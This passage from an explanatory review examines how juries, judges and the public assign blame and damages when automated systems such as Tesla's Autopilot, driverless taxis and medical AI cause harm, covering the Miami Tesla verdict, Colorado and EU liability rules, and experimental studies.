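People may want the company to pay even when they also blame the user. Nguyen and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Gabriel Lima and colleagues, *Who Should Pay When Machines Cause Harm?*, in which participants held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more. Proportionate liability makes that outcome difficult because each defendant's payment has to match its share of the fault. A juror who wanted the company to pay most of the damages would have to assign it most of the fault.

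Nguyen and colleagues propose a narrow exception. If two or more parties deployed or used a generative AI without reasonable care and unintentionally caused the same harm, they would be jointly and severally liable. Nevada and Oregon already make similar exceptions for some kinds of pollution, although defendants in those states normally pay only their own share. Under this rule, the third participant's division of fault in the manuscript example would give the author $75,000 instead of $30,000, even if the editor had no money.

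The rule would not help when jurors shift fault to the victim, because that fault still reduces the award. It could also be hard on a company that was only slightly careless. A deployer with 1 percent of the fault would owe the full $100,000 if the other 99 percent fell on a user with no money. Nguyen and colleagues accept that this could slow down small companies, but they expect the stronger incentive to prevent harm to outweigh that drawback.

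Jurors might also assign a little fault to a company they consider blameless so that the victim gets paid. Of the 58 answers that gave the deployer no fault before participants learned about joint and several liability, only two gave it some afterward. That is reassuring, but participants might have behaved differently if they had known that the user could not pay.

### The new rules in Colorado and the EU

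The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires courts to divide fault among an automated system's developers and deployers according to their relative fault, but only in lawsuits brought under the state's anti-discrimination laws over decisions the system materially influenced. The rule applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027, in areas such as hiring, housing, lending, insurance and health care.

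The bill assigns a share of the fault to the person who sues only if existing law already does. It also does not expand joint and several liability beyond what existing law permits. Suppose a rejected job applicant wins $100,000, with 60 percent of the fault assigned to the software's developer and 40 percent to the employer. If the developer is bankrupt and no existing law makes the employer pay the developer's share, the applicant gets $40,000.

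A developer is liable under this rule only if the employer used the software in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. In those cases, neither company can use a contract to shift its share of discrimination damages to the other. Employers also can't defend themselves by saying a machine made the decision. None of this affects a lawsuit over a car crash or a missed diagnosis.

The European Union has gone further for physical injuries. The European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024) counts software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. The directive covers products released from 9 December 2026 onward, a start date that the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved one day earlier. Member states have to bring their national laws into line by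 the same date, according to the law firm Covington (2025).

The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or causal link that the injured person has shown to be likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption.

Two other provisions limit the effect of blame leakage. If several companies in the supply chain are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim all of it from any of them. A company also can't reduce what it owes because a third party was partly at fault, such as a user who injured someone else with a defective AI. If a court put 10 percent of the fault for a €100,000 injury on the victim and 45 percent on such a user, the company could still owe €90,000. Blame that leaks to the victim remains a problem, because the victim's own carelessness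 can reduce the company's liability or remove it.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to property or data. It excludes property used only for work, any data used for work, and purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts this with the terms of JPMorgan's AI agent, under which the customer bears any losses. Under the directive, a company that sells an agent under its own brand would be liable without fault if the agent injured someone, but not if the agent lost their money.

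Although Nguyen and colleagues cite the directive as a precedent for their proposal, it would probably not help the victims in any of their four cases. The ransom and the lost book deal are financial losses, and the deleted files belonged to a business. The hospital patient suffered a kind of harm the directive covers, but his doctor testified that the AI's diet plan was safe.

Victims whose losses fall outside the directive have to rely on other laws, which differ between countries. The EU withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps this left. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament were split over whether to bring such rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

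## Do real juries decide as the experiments suggest?

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S toward Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers within the lane and controls the speed, but the driver is supposed to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the young couple standing next to it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend Dillon Angulo was badly injured.

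In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67 percent of the fault on the driver, McGee, and 33 percent on Tesla, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million. Carrier Management (2026) describes it as the first federal jury verdict on a fatal Autopilot crash. The case is the closest real counterpart to the experiments on shared control, because the driver and the system both failed.

### What the Miami jury heard

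The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) shows that both sides had strong evidence, much of it undisputed. Autopilot would have kept the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee was pressing the accelerator. He told the 911 operator, "I wasn't looking." He accepted that stopping at stop signs was his job and that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, a distance the car would cover in about 11 seconds at 62 mph.

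The owner's manual said the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet Tesla let drivers switch it on for two-lane county roads like this one. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it did not brake or sound an alarm. Autopilot shut itself off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before the crash, when the car was about 150 feet away and McGee was looking at the floor.

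Tesla also had a record of how McGee drove. In three months he had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. He often cleared them by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and turning Autopilot on again. On the final trip he had already received one strikeout and was one warning chime away from another.

Before the trial, the judge dismissed claims of a manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation, according to the defense law firm WSHB. That left claims of defective design and failure to warn. Both were strict liability claims, so the jurors did not have to decide whether Tesla had been careless. According to Tesla's post-trial motion (2025), the plaintiffs alleged three design faults, namely that Autopilot worked on roads it was not meant for, checked attention only through the driver's hands on the wheel, and braked automatically only for objects in the car's path.

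According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, the jurors found that a defect and McGee's negligence were both legal causes of the harm. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) takes the verdict to mean that the jurors accepted the first two design arguments.

| Award | Total | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's parents | $59 million | $19.5 million |
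| Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| All awards | $329 million | $242.6 million |

Like the people in Awad and Levine's experiments, the jury blamed the human more than the machine's side when both had made a mistake. It assigned Tesla less than the 43 to 49 percent of fault that the machine's side would have received based on the experiments' blame ratings. But McGee was speeding and had overridden the car's own speed limit, while the drivers in the experiments' stories had only failed to steer away.

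Tesla owed nearly three times as much money as McGee, although the jury assigned it half as much fault. McGee's 67 percent of the compensatory damages came to about $86 million, and Insurance Journal (2026) reports that McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. The jury also valued Angulo's losses at $70 million when his lawyers had asked for $54 million. That would fit Liu and Du's finding that people want more compensation for victims of automation, but nobody knows what the same jurors would have awarded if McGee had been driving an ordinary car.

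Evidence about Tesla's honesty may have contributed to the punitive award. Jurors heard suggestions that the company had deleted crash data. Tesla argued in its motion that this was a distraction, since the judge had already found no bad faith. But according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, after an independent researcher recovered data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist.

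### The appeal

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. On July 9 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting the company. They asked the court to rule for Tesla or order a new trial. If the court upheld liability, they wanted it to remove the punitive damages or limit them to three times the net compensatory damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups filed their own brief the same day. The Chamber (2026) listed the case as pending in August, and no ruling had been reported by early December.

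The size of the punitive award depends on the word "net." If the limit is three times Tesla's own share of the compensatory damages, or about $128 million, the award would fall by $72 million. If it is three times the full $129 million, or $387 million, the award would stand.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business law center, argues in its brief that a carmaker should not pay punitive damages in a strict liability case if it followed industry standards, took steps to reduce the risk, or was less at fault than someone else. It also points out that the jury made no specific findings about Tesla's moral culpability. If the court adopted the third limit, a company could avoid punitive damages whenever jurors put most of the fault on the person supervising its machine, which the experiments suggest they would often do.

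Judges have disagreed about similar evidence. In 2023 a Florida state judge found "reasonable evidence" that Elon Musk and other managers knew Autopilot was defective, and let another plaintiff seek punitive damages (Insurance Journal, *Judge Finds Evidence That Tesla, Musk Knew About Autopilot Defect*, 2023). A state appeals court reversed that decision in 2025 in *Tesla v. Banner*, and Tesla now relies heavily on the ruling.

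### Two trials that Tesla won

Tesla won two Autopilot trials in California in 2023, both described in InsideEVs' *Tesla Wins First U.S. Jury Trial Involving Fatal Autopilot Crash*. The first, in Los Angeles, was about a Model S that swerved into a curb and injured its driver. Jurors told Reuters afterward that they blamed the driver's distraction, because Tesla had warned drivers about the system. The second, in Riverside, was about a fatal crash, and the jury only had to decide whether a manufacturing defect had affected the steering.

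The Riverside verdict therefore doesn't conflict with the one in Miami. The Riverside jurors considered the one kind of defect that Judge Bloom had removed from *Benavides*, and they did not decide whether Autopilot's design encouraged drivers to stop paying attention. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the Riverside driver had also been drinking.

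The Los Angeles case is a better comparison, and whether the victim was the driver or a bystander may explain much of the difference. The injured driver in Los Angeles had received Tesla's warnings and could have heeded them, while Benavides Leon and Angulo were standing beside a parked car. Marchant and Bazzi pointed out in 2020 that a warning to the operator would not protect a manufacturer from claims by bystanders, who never receive it. Most of the crash experiments also involve an injured pedestrian or another driver, so they may be a poor guide to how jurors treat an owner who sues over their own crash.

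All three trials were about driver assistance, with a person legally in charge of the car. There is no comparable series of verdicts on driverless cars, diagnostic programs, hiring software or chatbots.

### Why verdicts are a poor sample

One loss in three trials is very weak evidence of how often Tesla would lose in general. Even if the three cases were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 91 percent.

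The cases that reach trial are also far from a random sample. The legal scholar Marc Galanter found that only 1.8 percent of federal civil cases ended in a trial in 2002, down from 11.5 percent in 1962. Companies can settle the cases they expect to lose. Suppose that 100 people sue a carmaker and 60 of them would win at trial. If the company recognizes and settles 50 of those 60 claims, juries will hear the other 50 cases, and plaintiffs will win only 10 of them. The win rate at trial would then be 20 percent, compared with 60 percent if all 100 cases had been tried.

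Companies can misjudge their chances, too. Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement offer before the Miami trial, according to Electrek (2026), and the verdict cost it four times as much. It has since settled other cases, including one over the death of Genesis Mendoza Martinez, whose Model S hit a fire truck on a California freeway at about 70 mph with Autopilot on in February 2023. IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), a Chinese technology site's report, attributes the settlement to a ruling that let the family pursue a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation. The terms are confidential, so any account of Tesla's reasons is a guess.

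Settlements also remove cases that would have tested the experiments in new ways. The family of Walter Huang, who died in a Tesla in 2018, settled just before trial in 2024. On the court's unused *Special Verdict Form*, jurors would have divided the fault by percentage among parties including Tesla and Caltrans, California's highway agency. Mock jurors in the crash experiments have rarely been able to blame the road.

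A real verdict also has no matching case in which a human made the decision instead of an automated system. Drivers without Autopilot have run the same stop sign in Key Largo and crashed, according to Judge Bloom's order. Someone hurt in one of those crashes would normally sue only the driver, so no jury would consider whether the carmaker should have prevented the crash. Even with hundreds of verdicts, researchers comparing automated cars with ordinary ones would also be comparing different defendants, legal claims and lawyers.

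### What a trial adds

Most vignettes tell participants what happened, but in the Miami trial the two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had turned off the automatic braking. The plaintiffs' experts, Alan Moore and Mary Cummings, testified that different design choices could have prevented the crash. Tesla replied that no car sold in 2019 could have avoided it. Moore also volunteered on the stand that his Model S was the best car he had ever had, and Cummings had conceded before the trial that she could not know whether McGee would have used his phone without Autopilot.

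Lawyers also decide what a case seems to be about. The plaintiffs wanted jurors to hear Musk's predictions about self-driving cars, although McGee said they had not influenced his purchase. Tesla complained that the trial had become about Musk. A vignette of a few hundred words usually leaves out the company's chief executive, its advertising and its behavior after the crash, all of which could affect punitive damages.

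Jurors in a real case also see the injured person or the family, and know that someone will have to pay what they award. This could make them more sympathetic to the victim or more careful with the evidence. These effects would probably occur whether a human or a machine had caused the harm, in which case they would change the overall size of awards more than the difference between awards in human and machine cases.

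### What deliberation changes

The Indiana Lawyer's *Tesla found partially liable for fatal 2019 crash* reports that the eight jurors in Miami deliberated for less than a day. Federal civil juries must normally be unanimous, so any juror who disagreed at first had to be persuaded or give way.

The side that starts with more votes on liability usually wins. In *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel reconstructed the first ballots of 225 criminal juries and found that the initial majority prevailed about nine times out of ten. If civil juries behave similarly, deliberation will seldom reverse the initial majority's view, but it will widen the differences between cases, as in the radiology example.

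Deliberation has a stronger effect on damages. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Daniel Kahneman studied more than 500 mock juries, with over 3,000 jury-eligible people, in *Deliberating About Dollars* (2000). Each person privately chose a level of punishment for a company, from 0 to 8, and an amount of punitive damages. Groups of six then had to agree on both. Their dollar awards were systematically higher than their median member's private choice. In 27 percent of the juries, the award was at least as high as every member's private choice.

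After deliberating, groups whose members favored severe punishment became more severe, and groups whose members favored mild punishment became milder. Suppose individuals rate the punishment a company deserves at 4.5 when its software caused a crash and at 3.5 when its employee did. Deliberation could push the first rating up and the second down, widening the one-point difference considerably. If the ratings were instead 7 and 6, both would probably rise, and the difference might not change much.

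Schkade and his colleagues thought the awards were higher because people who want to punish a company more find it easier to persuade the others than people who want to punish it less. They also found that juries' awards were even less predictable than individuals'. The $200 million award in Miami is therefore weak evidence of how angry the average juror was. It might have started as one juror's proposal, and a different jury of eight could have heard the same evidence and chosen $20 million.

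The mock juries all judged human-run companies, so researchers still need to test whether deliberation affects cases about machines differently. A juror might point out that a car cannot intend anything, or that the company could have corrected its software. Other jurors who had not thought of that argument could then adopt it.

### When the defendant is a company

Marchant and Bazzi quote a product liability scholar who wrote in 1982 of an "inherent juror bias" against corporate manufacturers. Valerie Hans has studied whether jurors are biased against corporations for decades, and her findings are more complicated.

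*Responses to Corporate Versus Individual Wrongdoing* (1989), which David Ermann co-wrote, reports an experiment in which students read about workers who became ill after clearing land contaminated with toxic waste. Some students read that "Mr. Jones" had hired the workers, and others read that "the Jones Corporation" had. The facts were otherwise the same. Students were more likely to hold the corporation liable, awarded more in damages against it, and saw it as more reckless.

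Jurors may treat companies more harshly than individuals because companies have more money. Robert MacCoun tested this in *Differential Treatment of Corporate Defendants by Juries* (1996) by including a wealthy individual as a defendant. Mock jurors treated the corporation more harshly than the wealthy individual, but they treated wealthy and poor individuals about the same. Hans's explanation is that people expect more of a company because it has more knowledge and staff and a better chance of foreseeing harm.

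That explanation fits automated systems well. A driver's employer may know little about what the driver does on the road, while Tesla had a log of McGee's 23 strikeouts. It could also explain why participants in Stojilović and colleagues' study blamed a taxi company about twice as much when its car drove itself, since the company then had more control over the driving.

Hans and William Lofquist interviewed 269 people who had served on civil juries in cases involving businesses. Most were fairly favorable to business and suspicious of people who sued, and they often examined whether the plaintiffs could have avoided the injury. The Los Angeles jurors who blamed the Tesla driver's distraction reasoned similarly. In Miami, Tesla could direct that suspicion at McGee, but not at the two plaintiffs.

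Jurors' accounts of their reasoning may be incomplete, and few would tell an interviewer that they had punished a company for being rich. The interviews also took place long before anyone sued over an automated car. Still, they are a good reason not to assume that jurors will find against a defendant just because it is a company. They suggest that a company will do worst when the plaintiff is blameless and the company knew more than anyone else about the danger.

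### The 2020 forecast

The size of the Miami award fits Marchant and Bazzi's forecast of larger and more frequent punitive damages, but Tesla's two earlier wins do not. The forecast was mainly about self-driving cars, and these three verdicts can't show whether it is right about those.

Marchant and Bazzi's account of what angers jurors has held up better, since the plaintiffs in Miami accused Tesla of both secrecy and overstating safety. They expected compliance with industry standards to give companies some protection, but the jury punished Tesla despite its argument that it had met those standards. The appeals court may yet give that argument more weight.

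Two of their reasons for optimism look doubtful for large fleets. One is that a company can update every car after a crash, so the same accident should happen only once or a few times. Tesla's accusers used this reasoning against the company by telling jurors about other Autopilot crashes, which Tesla said were too different to be relevant.

The other reason comes from an experiment in which people judged two chemical companies. One had two accidents in 10,000 trips and the other had two in 50,000, yet participants considered them equally reckless. Marchant and Bazzi thought that jurors who ignored the number of trips would help makers of self-driving cars, because safe cars would have few accidents. But a company that runs ten times as many trips at the same crash rate will have ten times as many accidents, and jurors who look only at the total would think it had become more reckless.

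Marchant and Bazzi also expected one large verdict to attract many more lawsuits. They cited lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup, which rose from 5,000 to more than 13,000 in the months after the first verdicts. Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* records that injury lawyers made a similar prediction about Tesla within days of the Miami verdict. By July 2026 the company faced claims of up to $14.5 billion, according to Electrek. That figure doesn't show how many new lawsuits followed the verdict, and some of the cases are older than the verdict, such as the one the Mendoza family filed in 2024.

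Finally, Marchant and Bazzi thought legislators would step in if they believed lawsuits were holding back safer cars. A 2026 Florida bill would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages against them only in narrow circumstances. It died in committee in March, four months before the state's attorney general asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict.

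## Do judges and other experts blame differently from the public?

If jurors treat the same harm differently when a machine causes it, one remedy would be to let trained people decide instead. Judges already try some injury cases without a jury, and they can reduce or overturn a jury's award. The case for building expert ethics into AI, discussed in a later section, also depends partly on whether training makes people less prone to the public's patterns of blame. Most of the evidence on this comes from judges.

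### Judges and the driverless taxi

Rachlinski and Wistrich gave short written cases to 967 judges, nearly all trial judges, at judicial education conferences in the United States and Canada. They estimate that over 90 percent of the judges present took part, so the sample was not limited to judges interested in technology.

The defendant was a taxi company that used both human drivers and fully driverless cars. In the materials, the two had similar accident rates. One of the company's taxis hit a pedestrian after sunlight flashed off a mirrored building. Depending on the version, the flash interfered with either the driver's vision or the car's sensors.

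In the first experiment, 531 judges divided fault between the company and a pedestrian who had been jaywalking and glancing at her phone. They gave the company an average of 52 percent when the taxi drove itself and 43 percent when a person drove. The published test statistic implies a difference of about 0.37 standard deviations. This difference is more than twice the gap in the largest crash experiment on lay people and similar to the gaps in the smaller ones. But Rachlinski and Wistrich did not give the same case to lay people, so their results can't show whether judges are harsher on machines than jurors are.

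The nine-point difference matters because in these judges' states a plaintiff who is more at fault than the defendant recovers nothing. Under the average split of fault, the pedestrian would recover 52 percent of her losses if the taxi drove itself and nothing if a person drove. Of the judges who read about the driverless taxi, 67 percent put at least half the fault on the company, compared with 51 percent of the other judges.

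The judges in Minnesota and Texas also read different names for the human driver.

| Who was driving | Average fault put on the company | Judges who put at least half on it |
|---|---|---|
| The car itself | 52% | 67% |
| Bonnie | 47% | 60% |
| DeShawn | 43% | 49% |
| Brad | 39% | 43% |

The average fault that judges assigned did not differ significantly between the three human drivers, but significantly more judges put at least half the fault on the company when Bonnie was driving than when Brad was. If a driver's first name can affect their decisions, the judges were not simply applying a consistent standard of care.

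Rachlinski and Wistrich accept that judges might have good reason to assign more fault to the driverless taxi, since its engineers, unlike a human driver, had time to get it right.

That argument doesn't apply to the second experiment, in which the company had already accepted full liability. A taxi had hit a man in a crosswalk, leaving him with lasting neck pain, severe headaches and numbness in one hand. The 436 judges only had to decide how much he should receive for pain and suffering. They all read the same description of his injuries, but the average award was $330,000 when the taxi drove itself and $256,000 when a person drove.

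The median award was $100,000 in both versions, so the difference came from the lowest and highest awards. About 13 percent of the judges awarded nothing against the human-driven taxi, compared with 6 percent against the driverless one. Awards of $1 million or more were also somewhat more common against the driverless taxi, but not significantly. A statistical test for such lopsided data found a reliable difference overall (p = 0.007). But more than a fifth of the judges gave no figure, many because they thought the case contained too little information.

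Some judges may have assumed that the driverless taxi hit the man harder because it did not brake. Others may have been angrier at the company and awarded more compensation as a result, as mock jurors sometimes do. The company's wealth can't explain the difference, because the same company owned both kinds of taxi. Rachlinski and Wistrich conclude that the judges were biased against driverless cars.

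Republican judges awarded an average of $365,000 against the driverless taxi and $172,000 against the human-driven one. Democratic judges awarded $430,000 and $409,000, a much smaller gap. Only 86 judges identified as Republicans, so the size of their gap is uncertain. The gap also seemed smaller among judges with more years on the bench, but this trend was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

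### Hindsight on the bench

Judges, like jurors, are supposed to ignore the outcome when they decide whether someone was careless. In 2016 Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan gave 84 German judges a criminal negligence case to test whether they could. Judges who knew what had happened thought the harm was more foreseeable than those who didn't, and they found negligence more often as a result, according to Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*. The judges were 31 years old on average and had at most eight years of trial experience, so the result may not hold for older judges.

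Oeberst and Goeckenjan noted that nearly all earlier experiments on lay people had found hindsight bias in negligence judgments, while the few on judges had produced mixed results. They don't expect professional training to prevent the bias, because they attribute it to careful thinking rather than haste. They argue that people explaining an event concentrate on the facts that led to it and neglect those that pointed the other way. If so, studying a crash log closely could make a judge more convinced that the crash was foreseeable.

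One proposal is to give expert witnesses in malpractice cases only the information the doctor had at the time. This would be easier with automated systems, because a court could show the expert the system's log only up to the moment of the decision. The expert would still guess that something had gone wrong, unless the court mixed in logs from cases that ended safely.

*What Juries Can't Do Well*, by Hastie and Viscusi, is the main source of the claim that judges resist hindsight better than the public. Hastie and Viscusi gave 277 citizens and 95 state judges a case in which a federal agency had ordered a railroad to stop using a stretch of track until it was improved. Some participants decided, before any accident, whether the order should stand. Others read that the trains had kept running and an accident had polluted a river, and decided whether the railroad should pay punitive damages.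 Among citizens, 33 percent decided against the railroad before the accident and 67 percent after it, compared with 15 and 25 percent of judges.

In *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, Lempert (1999) found from Hastie's unpublished data that only about half of the citizens had been asked to decide as jurors. The rest answered as ordinary citizens, and their answers changed much more.

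| Group | Against the railroad, before and after the accident | Estimated chance of a serious accident, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens acting as jurors | 37% → 59% | 37% → 56% |
| Citizens answering as citizens | 29% → 75% | 32% → 63% |
| Judges | 15% → 25% | 20% → 36% |

Knowing about the accident raised the estimated risk by 19 percentage points among people acting as jurors and by 16 among judges, which is not a significant difference. Decisions against the railroad rose by 22 points among the jurors and by 10 among the judges, but with only 47 to 87 people in each group, that difference could easily be chance too.

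Lempert also found that the versions gave people different information. People who decided before the accident read that derailments usually do little damage. Those who decided afterward did not, and they were told that the railroad had already been found negligent. Some of the apparent hindsight bias may therefore have been a reasonable response to different facts.

Exxon helped pay for Hastie and Viscusi's research while it faced $5 billion in punitive damages over the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Their recommendation that judges instead of juries set punitive damages would have suited the company. Lempert, who had worked with Hastie and vouched for his integrity, thought the study should be judged on its design rather than dismissed because of its sponsor.

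Even if judges have a small advantage over individual jurors, they may not have one over juries. MacCoun points out in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* that groups are somewhat less susceptible to hindsight bias than individuals.

### Putting a price on safety

Judges and the public may disagree more about companies that weigh the cost of a precaution against the lives it would save. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages to people who were severely burned in a Chevrolet Malibu. Viscusi's *Corporate risk analysis* attributes the award partly to the company's having compared the cost of changing the design with the cost of burn injuries.

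Viscusi also describes the case of Sergio Jimenez, a six-year-old who died when the rear door of a Chrysler minivan opened in a crash. Chrysler had estimated that a better latch would cost $100,000 for new tooling plus 50 cents per vehicle, and decided against it. The jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages. Viscusi thinks jurors in such cases compare the 50 cents with one child's death, when they should compare the cost for every vehicle with all the harm the change would prevent. But the family's lawyers also accused Chrysler of concealing the defect, so the jury may have been punishing the alleged concealment rather than the decision to save money on the latch.

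Viscusi gave almost 500 jury-eligible citizens different versions of a car accident case, including some in which the company had analyzed the risks and costs beforehand. Even a sound analysis did not make punitive damages less likely, and according to the working paper version, analyses made them more frequent. Awards were also higher when the company had placed a higher value on a life, apparently because jurors used that value as a starting point.

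Suppose a robotaxi company considers a sensor that would cost $500 for each of its 10,000 cars, or $5 million in total, and is expected to prevent 0.3 deaths. If the company values a life at $10 million, the sensor is worth $3 million, so the company doesn't buy it. A competitor that values a life at $2 million would value the same sensor at only $600,000. Viscusi's results suggest that if someone died, jurors might punish the first company more, even though it cares more about safety.

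This problem is hard to avoid with automated systems, because someone has to settle many of their trade-offs in advance. A company that programs a car has to choose how fast it will pass a school, and its engineers may record why they chose that speed, whereas a human driver never writes down how much risk to accept to save a minute. The makers of a diagnostic program have to decide how many false alarms they will accept to avoid one missed cancer. If jurors punish companies for keeping such records, companies have a reason to stop keeping them or to stop doing the analysis.

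A judge's instructions may not change how jurors set awards. In *Punitive Damages*, Viscusi (2002) found that mock jurors did not follow instructions designed to produce economically efficient awards, and that their awards depended on how the company's analysis was presented.

Judges seem to reason about risk better than the public, though not reliably well. Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* reports that state judges made fewer errors than jury-eligible citizens in assessing damages, had more accurate beliefs about risk, and were less inclined to insist on zero risk. But his *How Do Judges Think About Risk?* found that judges still misinterpreted negligence rules and made systematic errors, particularly about rare accidents with large losses. A fatal crash by a driving system with a good safety record would be an accident of this kind.

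In the railroad study, the size of the loss barely affected citizens' verdicts. Improving the track would have cost $2.3 million. Some citizens read that the accident had caused $24 million in damage, and others read that it had caused $240,000. For the second group, the improvement would have cost almost ten times as much as the accident, so on those figures it would not have been worthwhile even if the accident had been certain. Yet 66 percent of this group decided against the railroad, compared with 68 percent of those who read about the larger loss.

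The judges who knew about the accident decided against the railroad only if their own estimate of the risk made the repair worth more than 3.6 times its cost. Hastie and Viscusi saw this as a sign of rationality. But as Lempert points out, they never showed the judges the $240,000 version, so judges might have ignored the size of the loss too. A company can also be reckless about a risk of great damage and be lucky that little occurs.

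Vidmar (2004), in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, criticizes the wider series of punitive damages experiments that includes these studies. Exxon funded much of the series. The mock trials were very short, favored the plaintiff and left out arguments that a real defendant would make. Vidmar also cites his research with Mary Rose, which found only about 23 punitive awards a year in Florida's state courts between 1989 and 1998. Just over 7 percent of these, fewer than two a year, were in product liability cases. The experiments may therefore show how jurors react to a cost calculation without showing how often it leads to punishment.

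### Physicians and the public

Physicians know more than most people about how hospitals use diagnostic programs, but they are also the most likely to be sued. In *Public vs Physician Views of Liability for Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Dhruv Khullar and colleagues compared physicians' and the American public's opinions on who should be liable when care that involves a medical AI leads to an error.

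| Who should be liable | Public | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| The physician | 66.0% | 57.3% |
| The company that sold the AI | 32.9% | 43.8% |
| The health care organization | 22.6% | 29.2% |

Most people in both groups would hold the physician liable. The differences of 7 to 11 points could reflect physicians' knowledge of how little control they have over the software their hospital buys, or simply a preference that someone else pay. Asking physicians about errors in another profession, such as an airline pilot's use of an autopilot, would help distinguish these explanations.

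The two groups look more alike when they judge a particular case. In the chemotherapy experiment, German physicians and lay people both favored the doctor who accepted the AI's standard advice.

### Bias, values or knowledge?

The evidence that experts are less biased than the public is weak. Judges put more fault on a driverless car, as lay people often do. Knowing that an accident had happened also raised judges' estimates of its risk about as much as it raised the estimates of citizens acting as jurors.

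In the railroad study, 37 percent of the citizens acting as jurors opposed the railroad when asked to decide before any accident, compared with 15 percent of the judges. That 22-point gap accounts for most of the 34-point gap after the accident. The judges may have known more about how companies handle risk, or they may have been more sympathetic to business. They were about to attend a program in law and economics, which Lempert suspects attracted judges with pro-business views. Because the case was invented, nobody knows the true risk of an accident, so the study can't show whether the judges or the citizens were closer to it.

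Values explain some of the public's hostility to cost calculations better than bias does. MacCoun notes that everyone in Viscusi's experiment knew about the accident, so hindsight bias can't easily explain why people treated companies that had done an analysis differently from those that hadn't. He suggests that people's ideas of justice may conflict with the principles of risk analysis. The belief that it is wrong to knowingly leave a person in danger to save money is a moral judgment rather than a statistical mistake.

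The desire for zero risk may also be reasonable. Hastie and Viscusi cite research in which consumers valued cutting the risk of injury from a household chemical from 5 in 10,000 to zero more than cutting it from 15 in 10,000 to 5, although the second change prevents twice as many injuries. They consider this irrational. Lempert replies that eliminating a risk also eliminates the worry and the need for precautions. But wanting zero risk doesn't justify ignoring the risks of the alternative. A patient who rejects a diagnostic program because it sometimes misses cancers still has to rely on a radiologist, who also misses some.

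Moving decisions from juries to judges would therefore probably do less to reduce bias than to change whose values count. Judges do have the advantage of being able to explain their decisions in writing. Rachlinski and Wistrich hope that these explanations would expose indefensible prejudices against driverless cars or produce good reasons for treating the cars differently. But in their earlier tests on other kinds of cases, having judges explain their decisions did not make them rely less on misleading intuitions.

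## Do people want machines to follow the same moral rules as humans?

Blame ratings are a poor guide to what people want a machine to do. In the Cardiff driving experiments, participants blamed the self-driving car more than the human whether it broke the law or obeyed it. Some researchers therefore ask about norms, meaning what people think someone should or may do in a given situation. The philosophers Markus Kneer and Juri Viehoff use the term "value fork" for the difference when people think a machine ought to act differently from a human in the same situation.

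### The mine-train dilemma

Much of this research uses a story from *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015). Four miners are on a train that has lost its brakes and steering and is about to hit a wall, which would kill them all. Either a repairman or an advanced repair robot, depending on the version, can flip a switch to divert the train onto a side rail, where it would kill one other miner.

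Consequentialists judge an action by its results and would normally divert the train, because one death is better than four. Deontologists, who reason from rules, may refuse because they think it is wrong to kill an innocent person even to save others. The single miner's death is a side effect here, since diverting the train would save the four even if the side rail were empty. In means-end versions of the dilemma, the victim's death saves the others, for example because the body stops the train.

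Malle and Scheutz's team ran two experiments with 316 people in total. Participants expected a robot, more strongly than a human, to sacrifice one miner, and they blamed the robot more than the human for doing nothing. In *Which robot am I thinking about?* (2016), the team reported three more studies in which people blamed a human more for diverting the train than for doing nothing, but blamed a robot more for doing nothing. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (2021), found that people in Japan and the United States similarly blamed robots that failed to act.

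However, blame also depends on the kind of robot. Participants in the 2016 studies mostly pictured a mechanical one. According to *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021), people blamed only mechanical-looking robots more for inaction than for action. They blamed humanoid robots and AIs without a body more for acting, just as they did humans. A diagnostic program has no body, so the results for mechanical robots may not apply to it.

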